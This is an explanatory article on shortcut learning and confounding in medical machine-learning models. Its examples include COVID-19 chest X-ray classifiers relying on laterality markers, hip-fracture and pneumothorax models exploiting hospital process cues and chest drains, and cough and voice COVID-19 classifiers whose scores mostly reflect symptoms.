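Dataset I was built the same way as the data used for the published models. Dataset II was meant to be better, because both halves come from one region and the same research team published them. However, one half comes from several hospitals and the other from a single hospital, and the two halves date from different periods.

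The main network was a DenseNet-121, a standard design that several published models had also used. Earlier teams had mostly released instructions for building their models rather than the trained models themselves. Training involves chance, so the same instructions can produce different networks. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers therefore created and audited hundreds of variants.

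Models trained on Dataset I did very well on new films from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. This presumably means half of the AUC above 0.5, since halving a near-perfect AUC would leave no skill, and the researchers discuss the skill that remained. Models trained on Dataset II also had high internal scores and low external ones. Maguolo and Nanni had proposed looking for negative films that resemble the COVID-19 films. The Valencian result suggests that negative and COVID-19 films are not similar enough just because they share a region and a publisher.

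A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested three.

The first explanation for the gap was that large networks are unusually prone to picking up accidental patterns. To test it, the researchers trained AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and a logistic regression on 1,024 features computed from each film by a DenseNet that had been trained on everyday photographs. Only the regression's weights were fitted to X-rays. Neither model narrowed the gap, so simplicity alone doesn't prevent shortcuts. The logistic regression is as simple as many interpretable baselines, but its inputs are unnamed image features, which evidently also contained information about the source dataset. A model that uses only a patient's age and symptoms can't respond to a laterality marker, because it doesn't receive the image.

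The second possible cause was the training task. The main network predicted 14 other chest conditions alongside COVID-19, and dropping these didn't help.

The third was a difference in what the labels meant. Many of the GitHub films came from journal articles, whose authors probably chose films with visible signs of disease. The Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, and some patients with a positive test have clear lungs, so a model that had properly learned the visible signs would miss them. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencian films, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

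### Moving the markers and the shoulders

Ruling out three alternatives makes shortcuts more likely but doesn't identify them. To look for them, DeGrave and colleagues started with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction. Their method gradually blends a film without COVID-19 into the film under study, adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each pixel along the way, and averages the result over many starting films.

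The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, which differed in style between the positive and negative collections, and arrows and other annotations found only in the GitHub films. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one film with COVID-19, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region. Apart from the lungs, radiologists don't routinely use any of these areas to look for COVID-19.

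A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not which features in those parts matter. To identify those features, the researchers used a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to convert images of one kind into another and back. One network learned to alter COVID-negative X-rays so that a separate network could not distinguish them from positive ones, and the other learned to do the reverse. Training also required that an X-ray converted by both networks in turn come back nearly unchanged, which discouraged needless alterations.

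When this system added signs of COVID-19 to a film, it made both lungs more opaque, and when it removed them it made the lungs clearer. Radiologists use the same kind of change to recognise the disease. This is the best evidence in the models' favour, because it shows that neural networks could learn real signs of COVID-19 even from these data. But the system also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered films to the opposite class, so the alterations included most of the features they used. Because the lungs, markers and borders all changed together, the test couldn't show how much each one mattered.

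In the final experiment, the researchers swapped only the laterality markers between a film with COVID-19 and one without. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured the effect in log odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Replacing the positive film's marker with the negative film's lowered the model's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. None of the 1,000 random swaps lowered them further. Giving the negative film the positive film's marker raised its log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn odds of 1 to 10,000 into about 100 to 1. Only four random swaps raised them more.

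They tested the shoulders in the same way. The shoulders tended to appear at the top border of the image in films with COVID-19 and slightly lower in the others. Moving the shoulders and collarbones of a negative film into the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, which multiplied the odds by about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

These figures are for individual films, so they don't show what share of the AUC came from markers or posture. But the swaps are stronger evidence than the maps, because they changed the cue directly and left the patient's lungs the same.

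### Shortcuts that carry over to new hospitals

External testing exposed these models, but it works only when the shortcut breaks at the new hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the film's projection (whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or from the back). The networks also did both tasks well on the other dataset. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative films. A COVID-19 model could therefore use any of these cues at a new hospital.

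This could inflate an external score. If 60% of the COVID-19 patients at two hospitals are men, compared with 40% of the other patients, a model that detects only sex has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, and therefore an AUC of 0.60, at both hospitals. The external test would show no drop. Alex DeGrave gave the Allen School a similar example, in which a system detects that a patient is elderly and predicts that COVID-19 is more likely. The prediction is reasonable, but a doctor who already knows the patient's age learns nothing from it and may mistake it for a finding about the lungs.

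DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of that performance disappeared on the other dataset, and shortcuts that also work there could explain some of the rest. The second point is less certain, because the experiments on sex and projection show that networks can detect both at a new hospital, but not how heavily the COVID-19 models relied on them.

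These models probably did little practical harm. DeGrave thought they were rarely or never used in clinics, since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. A later review of the field found no model fit for clinical use.

### Cropping to the lungs

Ben Ahmed and colleagues used software to crop each film to a box around the lungs, aiming to remove the markers, borders and shoulders that a model might use as shortcuts. They also avoided images copied from publications and worked with data as close to raw as they could get. Their 655 COVID-19 films came from Spain, Germany and Arkansas. The 1,069 comparison films, all taken before the pandemic, showed other kinds of pneumonia and came from three collections.

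When they trained and tested on a mixture of all the sources, the best network had an AUC of 0.997. They found this suspicious, because expert radiologists struggle to diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone. They then trained on one source per class and compared the results on seen and unseen sources:

| COVID-19 films / other pneumonia films in training | AUC, seen sources | AUC, unseen sources |
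|---|---|---|
| Germany / NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region / Valencia hospital | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score in the first row comes from 30 test films, and the 0.38 from more than 900. As in the experiment with the children's films, a result this far below 0.5 suggests that the network had learned something systematic about the sources, which then led to wrong predictions. The Valencian model did a little worse on seen sources and better on unseen ones, so it may have learned some real signs of disease.

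Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspected that some confounders carry over between sources. The Valencian model classified 88% of the Arkansas films correctly, while the German model classified only 68% correctly. This is weak evidence because all the Arkansas films showed COVID-19, so a model can do well on them just by calling more films positive.

The researchers trained the German model further on 80 COVID-19 films and 80 pneumonia films from sources new to it, and its accuracy on those sources improved. But the new COVID-19 films all came from Spain and the new pneumonia films all came from Stanford, so the model may only have learned to tell those two sources apart. Heat maps of what the model was using were inconclusive, and the researchers say they haven't shown that it learned medically relevant features.

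Cropping is not enough to hide which collection an image came from, as Compton and colleagues' results with central squares had suggested. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, sampled 100,000 films from each of four large public chest X-ray collections and removed everything except the lungs, the heart and the aorta. A network still identified the collection about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then replaced each film with software-drawn outlines of its organs, which contained no X-ray texture. The same kind of network still identified the collection about 89% of the time. The outlines may reflect differences in the patients' age, sex or build, or in how staff positioned them. The outlining software may also behave slightly differently on each collection's images.

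### Contrast and sharpness

Some of the information that identifies an image's dataset remains inside the lungs, because imaging machines and their software differ in how much contrast they give an image and how sharp they make it. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, call these differences intrinsic shortcuts, because cropping can't remove them and signs of disease also consist of contrast and fine detail.

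Their method tests a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, divided them at random into two halves and altered the contrast of one half. Since none of the X-rays showed disease, a network that learned to separate the halves could only be using contrast. They trained a second kind of network to detect differences in sharpness in the same way.

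Each network then had to pass two checks on films from Henry Ford Health, a Michigan hospital system. The films of patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and months, so contrast and sharpness should not have predicted the label. In the first check, the networks' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. In the second, the researchers added an artificial difference in contrast or sharpness, and the networks detected it perfectly. The first check matters more, because the AUCs would have been well away from 0.5 if COVID-19 itself changed a film's overall contrast or sharpness much.

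The researchers applied the networks to COVIDx, a public collection built for COVID-Net, one of the best-known COVID-19 models. Sharpness alone separated its positive and negative films with an AUC of 0.84, and contrast alone with an AUC of 0.81. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these collections has patients with and without COVID-19 from the same 11 hospitals in the Valencia region, over the same three months. DeGrave and colleagues had instead paired COVID-19 films from that region with older films from a single hospital.

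Zhang and colleagues then trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford films, which were similar in number. These are their AUCs:

| Training films | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia region | American multi-centre archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing by the internal test results would have picked the wrong model. On external data, the COVIDx model lost about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing, while the Henry Ford model lost almost none. Maguolo and Nanni say that an Italian team that had gathered its own 250 films with COVID-19 and 250 without reported an AUC of 0.80. A realistic AUC for this task is therefore probably around 0.8. Even that may be too high, because a shortcut such as age or sex could raise scores equally at all four places.

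Taking both COVID-positive and COVID-negative films from many hospitals helps, but has limits. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 examinations from British hospitals. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on 852 films from Granada in Spain. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases, as one would expect of models that detect lung disease in general. In the British data, a film's date was still a clue to its label, because the researchers counted every film from before 2019 as negative.

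### When a new machine causes the drop

All these studies treat a fall in performance at a new hospital as a sign of shortcuts. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) found a large fall even though a film's source could not have predicted its label. They used 924 films from two hospitals in northern Spain and three makes of X-ray machine. Exactly half the films in every training and test set showed COVID-19.

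They trained a network on 300 films from a Fujifilm machine at the first hospital and tested it on sets of 94. Its AUC fell by 0.098 at the second hospital on the same model of machine, and by a further 0.091 on a Carestream machine there. On a General Electric machine at that hospital, the total loss was 0.335, which left the network guessing. The researchers mainly blame the machine's response function, the rule that converts the X-rays reaching the detector into brightness. It is logarithmic for the first two makes and linear for General Electric. (The General Electric machine also processes its images differently, so the study can't fully separate the two causes.)

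When the researchers grouped the test films by this network's internal features, the groups matched the three makes of machine rather than the disease, even after they had cropped the films to remove metal markers. The network may have learned to recognise COVID-19 only in films from Fujifilm machines. Yet heat maps suggested that it was using the cloudy areas in the lungs, as it should.

Unfamiliar machines may likewise have caused some of the drop in performance between America and Spain in DeGrave and colleagues' models, by changing how real signs of disease look. The marker swaps don't have this ambiguity, because the prediction changed while the machine and the lungs stayed the same.

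## Traces of treatment and hospital workflow

Laterality markers and scanner noise come from how staff made an image. A model can also pick up traces that doctors' earlier decisions about a patient left in records and on scans. A model that relies on these traces may pass an external test and still give doctors no new information. The same is true of a model that relies on signs of the portable X-ray machines that hospitals use for their sickest patients.

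### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known case involves patient records rather than images. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

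The reason was that a third method, which learned readable if-then rules, had learned a rule that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern was true in the data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. Asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner (Caruana, 2017, *Transparent ML*). A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would withhold the treatment that had made the risk low.

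The researchers could read the asthma rule and delete it. Logistic regression had learned the pattern too, and they could correct it by changing a single weight. Nobody demonstrated that the neural networks had learned it, but Caruana and colleagues think they certainly had. The researchers could also have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma variable. They rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

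The original network probably learned other misleading patterns besides the one about asthma. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalised additive model, with some pairs of variables added, to the project's second data set of 14,199 patients. The model's curves showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that the latter two groups also got earlier or more aggressive care. The rule-based method had found no rule about chest pain, so nobody in the 1990s was warned about it. A conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, expresses the belief that the original network had learned the chest pain pattern too.

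A model can score well on test data despite such an error because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Asthmatics in the test data also survived unusually often, so rating them as low-risk makes the model more accurate, and correcting the error would probably lower its AUC.

The networks' advantage was also small on the second data set. They had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, and the readable model beat it by 0.014 (0.857 against 0.843), which leaves the networks less than 0.01 ahead of the readable model.

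### Blood tests at four in the morning

The readable pneumonia model also assigned a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, presumably because doctors seldom order that test for people who look well. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined this effect for 272 kinds of laboratory test in *Biases in electronic health record data*, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each patient and kind of test, they picked one order at random from a single year and predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after that year ended. All the models included age, sex and race. One set added the test result, while another added only the test's timing: the hour, the day of the week and the time since any earlier test of the same kind.

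The timing of a test order predicted survival better than the test result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). Whether a test was ordered at all was significantly associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. Ordering a test was usually associated with a higher chance of death, but for 22 tests, such as those typical of routine check-ups, the chance was lower.

White blood cell counts show how strong the effect can be. In each row below, the patients on the left had a normal count and those on the right an abnormal one:

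| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival (low / high count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at 4 am | 85.4% | Taken at 4 pm | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Taken on a Sunday | 87.8% | Taken on a Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% / 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill, so the hour of a test partly reflects their judgement, though clinic schedules and other routines also affect it. Agniel and colleagues argue that analysts should not dismiss such data as noise, because it can improve predictions. That is right for forecasting deaths across a hospital, but the doctor who ordered the test learns little from its timing, because they already know why they ordered it. The 68% figure also comes from models that used one kind of test at a time, so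 it doesn't show that timing would predict better than a full set of results.

Researchers have mistaken hospital routines for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that scientists first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that it arose at least partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those in the sickest class they compared had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest. Some newer studies, such as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, include control analyses of how much the pattern of testing contributes to their models' predictions.

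### Hip fractures and the paperwork around an X-ray

An image model may be able to infer some of the details of when and why a doctor ordered a scan from the image alone. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested how much such information matters. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3% of them showing a fracture, from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. They also recorded five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital process variables, including the department, the scanner, the date and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

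Models could predict every one of these variables from the X-ray better than chance. The scanner was easiest, as in chest X-rays, and the AUC for priority orders was 0.79. The researchers then predicted fractures from different combinations of inputs, using only the variables that staff would know when they took the X-ray:

| Inputs | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient traits | 0.79 |
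| Hospital process | 0.89 |
| Image and patient traits | 0.86 |
| Patient traits and hospital process | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.91 |

The hospital process variables alone did much better than the image, and adding the image to them brought no improvement. The image model therefore has no advantage over a baseline that includes these variables. When the model also had the patient traits, however, the image raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with bones, because the X-ray could have supplied some of the information missing from many records.

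### Matching the patients

Badgeley and colleagues used matching to test whether the image model was detecting fractures or only the circumstances around them. They kept all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and changed the set of fracture-free X-rays used for comparison.

The researchers measured how different two patients were by Gower's method, which scores each variable from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) and averages the scores. For example, if the variables are age, sex and scanner, and ages in the data span 80 years, two women aged 80 and 72 who were X-rayed on different scanners score 0.1 for age, 0 for sex and 1 for scanner, an average of about 0.37. For each fracture, the researchers chose the most similar patient without one, and used each comparison X-ray only once. Once patients are matched on a variable, a model can gain little by detecting it.

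They did this three times, with more variables each time, and also drew a random comparison group. The false alarm rates below come from counts in the 2018 preprint by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues:

| Comparison X-rays | AUC | Fractures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient traits | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
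| Matched on traits and hospital process | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

With full matching, the model was no better than guessing. It still flagged about three-quarters of the fractures, but also nearly two-thirds of the matched patients without fractures. Matching on age and sex alone had hardly changed the AUC, so a team that stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the model did not rely on shortcuts.

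The fully matched test had only 411 X-rays, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58. This shows that most of the original performance was lost, but it does not rule out some real skill. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula for the interval treats every X-ray as independent and the X-rays came from just 186 patients.

The design of the image model limits the conclusion more than the sample size does. The researchers shrank each whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs. They then condensed the output to ten numbers and fitted a logistic regression to those. A thin fracture line could easily have been lost in these steps. They chose this simple method to compare many models quickly. The scanner predicted eight of the ten numbers better than any other patient or process variable did. The result shows that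 a model can reach 0.78 while detecting hardly any fractures directly, but it doesn't show that better models do the same.

### A fracture model that survived matching

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a much stronger model, which Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and described in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). Its AUC was 0.99 with random comparison X-rays and stayed at 0.99 with matched ones.

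The Adelaide model was almost certainly detecting the fractures themselves, although the test was easier to pass there because the data had fewer variables to match on. An unrecorded cue would have to predict fractures extraordinarily well to explain an AUC of 0.99. All the process variables together reached only 0.89 in New York, where they were more strongly associated with fractures than in Adelaide.

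The two projects differed in many ways. Gale and colleagues had about 45,000 training images, around 12% of them with a fracture, while the New York model was trained on 572 fractures. Gale's team first used a separate network to find the top of the thigh bone and crop the X-ray to it, so the fracture network received that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and little of the film's edge. A radiologist on the project repeatedly reviewed the cases where a trained model disagreed with the labels, which raised the labels' accuracy from about 95% to over 99.9%. In New York, software inferred the labels from doctors' notes and labelled an image positive if it showed a fracture anywhere.

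Gale and colleagues also excluded hips with metal implants, which they considered a separate diagnostic problem. Surgeons often repair fractures with metal, so excluding them removed an obvious trace of treatment. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that their model may have relied on other cues partly because the data included few fractures, and that cropping may reduce such reliance.

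The Adelaide model also ranked patients well in California. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.994 on 400 Adelaide X-rays, against 0.969 for five radiologists, and 0.980 on 81 X-rays from Stanford. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, the share of fractures detected fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which would have made the model unusable at Stanford. To detect 97.4% of the fractures there, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. The AUC did not show this problem because it does not depend on the threshold. A model can therefore rely on real signs of disease and still not be ready for use at another hospital. It can also make mistakes that a person would not. The Adelaide model missed one fracture in which the bone had visibly shifted, and it was wrong on half of a small number of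 hips with abnormal bones or joints.

### Chest drains and surgical ink

Matching on a variable requires a record of it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the information developers have about their images. For collapsed lungs, a radiologist found the cue by looking at the model's mistakes.

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up on X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUC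 was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The headline figure therefore mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. These patients are usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the cases had a drain, but this doesn't fit their AUCs. If they compared the cases with and without drains against the same healthy films, the overall AUC must be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. The overall AUC of 0.87 then implies that about 60% of the cases had a drain. Labels that other researchers later used for NIH test films give 63%.

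Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with networks trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection. Each test had 300 films with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. Only the share of cases with drains varied:

| Pneumothorax cases in the test | AUC, Stanford films | AUC, NIH films |
|---|---|---|
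| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

On the NIH films, which came from a different hospital, the AUC dropped by 0.036 for cases with drains and by 0.112 for cases without them. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 films raised all the scores but did not close the gap between the two groups. The most likely explanation is that the networks use the drain, but the gap alone doesn't prove this because patients with drains may differ in other visible ways.

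The 2026 study of MedCLIP by Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap on the NIH films, with AUCs of 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without. But the groups are different, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the films without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. Within each group, either every film has a drain or none does, so the drain can't help to separate the ill from the healthy. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem.

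Drains were also a weak clue in these data. According to the labels, they appeared in 63% of the films with a pneumothorax and 46% of the others, so a rule based only on drains would have an AUC of about 0.59. The labels for the films without pneumothorax may be wrong because software generated them. The researchers checked five of these films and found a drain in three that the software had labelled as having none.

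Surgical ink on skin is a similar cue because it can show that a doctor found a mole suspicious and marked it before removal. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Winkler and colleagues added such markings to close-up images of skin lesions and found that this could flip the output of a melanoma-recognition network. Like the marker swaps in the COVID-19 study, this test changed only the cue.

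### Whether a drain counts as a shortcut

A chest drain is excellent evidence of a pneumothorax, so it doesn't fit the earlier definition of a shortcut as something that is not evidence of the condition the model is meant to detect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a non-causal feature, but a collapsed lung does cause it, through a doctor who diagnoses and treats the collapse. The collapse also causes the visible lung edge that radiologists look for. Unlike the lung edge, the drain appears only after somebody has made the diagnosis.

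The definition still works if "the condition" is specific enough. A model for an emergency department should detect an undiagnosed pneumothorax. Patients with one have no drain for it, so a model that relies on drains is using a shortcut. For a researcher counting past cases in an archive, the drain is legitimate evidence and the same model may be good.

Asthma is harder to classify because it is recorded before anyone decides how to treat the pneumonia. But its link to survival depends on intensive care, and the model's predictions are supposed to help decide who gets that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The model predicts what will happen under the usual care, which is what an insurer needs, but a doctor choosing a treatment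 needs to know what would happen without that care.

A doctor who already knows about a priority order or a recent fall may count it twice if the model's score also reflects it. DeGrave raised the same problem about age in COVID-19 models. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a model acting on its own can benefit from such cues. To imitate a radiologist who counts them twice, they combined the image score and the patient traits as if the two were independent. This method had an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, but double counting can also make each patient's estimated risk too extreme, which the AUC doesn't measure.

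## Advantages largely recovered by symptoms or tumour grade

A deep model can appear to detect something hidden while mostly inferring facts that people can record directly. If the interpretable baseline leaves those facts out, the deep model's measured advantage includes whatever it gains from them. The best-documented examples are models that diagnose COVID-19 from the sound of a voice or cough.

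### Diagnosing COVID-19 from sound

*COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) proposed that a network could identify infected people from a cough alone, even if they had no symptoms. It used forced coughs collected from 5,320 people through a website, and reported detecting every infected person without symptoms. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence for diagnosis from sound, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires* (Shimon, Shafat and colleagues, 2021) had already given some reason for doubt. Its audio models were 80% accurate, while six questions about symptoms were 83% accurate.

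The UK Health Security Agency collected a much larger data set to check the claims. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings from 67,842 adults, of whom 23,514 had tested positive on a PCR test. Each person read out a sentence, breathed out sharply three times, and coughed once and then three times. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance. They trained two deep networks and a standard classifier that used 6,373 hand-designed measurements of each recording.

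The best results came from applying a network pretrained on more than two million audio clips to recordings of the spoken sentence. When the researchers split the participants at random into training and test sets, the network's AUC was 0.846, similar to the scores in earlier papers.

### How recruitment strengthened the link with symptoms

Participants joined through two channels. NHS Test and Trace mainly tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person, and at first the study invited only those with a positive result. The REACT-1 survey tested a random sample of the population. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, planned the study's test sets after examining its first 37,018 usable submissions:

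| Recruitment channel | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

A rule based only on the channel a person came through would have an AUC of 0.97. The early COVID-19 X-ray collections had almost the same flaw. Recordings don't include the channel, but the two groups differed in ways a microphone can pick up. People who tested positive were 12 years younger at the median, and far more of them had symptoms.

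Infection causes symptoms, so part of that link is real. Recruitment made it stronger because both infection and symptoms affected who joined. Infected people without symptoms seldom had a reason to use Test and Trace, so few of them enrolled. (Carriero and colleagues' kidney simulation produced a misleading link with age in the same way, by keeping only hospital patients.) The effect is clear from a rule that predicts COVID-19 for anyone who reports a symptom:

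| Group | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study participants | 96% | 27% | 0.85 |
| Illustrative general population | 65% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Test set matched on symptoms | 93% | 93% | 0.50 |

Among the study's participants, the network did no better than asking a single yes-or-no question. An external test on participants recruited in the same way might not have revealed this. In another well-known audio data set, 84% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 49% of the others.

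### What would count as a real acoustic signal

Coppock and colleagues required three properties of a useful acoustic sign of COVID-19:

1. The infection causes it, so it should also appear in other groups of infected people.
2. People can't readily identify it themselves. If they can, a questionnaire is simpler.
3. It is common among infected people and rare among everyone else, so that a test based on it would be useful in practice.

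A cough meets the first requirement, since it is evidence of COVID-19 and not a shortcut, but it fails the second because it is a nameable feature that a baseline ought to include.

To look for a signal with all three properties, the researchers built a test set of 907 people with COVID-19 and 907 without, matched on recruitment channel, age band, gender, asthma, and reports of cough, sore throat, breathlessness, runny nose or any symptom. The network's AUC on this set was 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644).

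The fall in AUC from 0.846 to 0.619 slightly overstates the effect of matching, because the network that scored 0.846 had more than twice as much training data. The network that scored 0.619 had an AUC of 0.800 on the larger, unmatched test set from which the matched cases came. It scored 0.621 on a second matched set of people who joined later. Training on matched participants hardly helped, giving AUCs of 0.635 and 0.604 on the two matched sets. The field began with coughs, but they did worse than speech, with a single cough giving an AUC of 0.56 on the first matched set.

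Pigoli and colleagues compared the standard audio classifier with a logistic regression that used only recorded facts about the participants. Their "designed" test set deliberately included many unusual cases, such as infected people without symptoms, older people with COVID-19, and speakers of languages absent from the training data.

| Inputs | Random test set | Designed test set | Matched test set |
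|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Recorded facts | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The simple model was far ahead until matching removed most of the information it used. Its remaining 0.59 presumably came from recorded facts that were not used for matching, such as fever or a lost sense of smell, or from age differences within each ten-year band. The matched groups therefore still differed on facts that the study had recorded.

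### Is the remaining 0.62 also confounded?

An AUC of 0.62 is low but clearly above chance. It could come from a real acoustic sign of infection, or from something the study didn't record, such as background noise or an unreported symptom. Yes-or-no answers also leave out severity. Two people who both report a cough may sound quite different, and a questionnaire could ask how bad the cough is.

Coppock and colleagues tested for confounding in two ways. In one, they reduced each recording to a few numbers that captured how uninfected people's recordings differ from one another, then trained a deliberately crude classifier on those numbers. With up to about 14 numbers per recording, the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish coughing from laughing, so the researchers reasoned that it was too crude to detect COVID-19 and that its correct answers probably came from confounders. When they removed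 the people it had classified correctly, the deep network's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 0.59 to 0.51, where 0.50 is guessing.

This is weak evidence, because if two models use the same real sign, removing the people one model classifies correctly will also make the other look worse. The coughing and laughing task makes it less likely that the crude classifier could detect a real sign, but doesn't rule it out.

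In the other test, the researchers replaced every infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person in the matched set, but kept the infected label. If the standard classifier had been detecting a sound unique to COVID-19, its AUC should have fallen to about 0.50. It only fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that part of its success came from sounds that uninfected people also make or record. These could include background noise or the effects of other illnesses. The researchers consider both tests suggestive, not conclusive.

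### Added value over a baseline

Matching can reveal whether a recording contains information beyond the matched symptoms, but not how much that information would help a screening programme. Coppock and colleagues therefore selected test participants to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people, and with the same spread of ages in both groups. They compared the network with a model that used symptoms and background facts such as age and smoking, and then gave that second kind of model the network's output as well:

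| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 |
| Symptoms and background facts | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

Adding audio to the symptom model raised its score by 0.030, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the two models separately misses this contribution, because the audio model alone scored 0.024 lower than the symptom model.

The 0.030 is the added value, which is the performance of a model with the baseline's inputs and the deep model's output minus that of the baseline alone, both measured on the same new cases. This comparison is relevant because a doctor who already knows the patient's symptoms can use the recording as well. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, define the question this way for any new medical marker.

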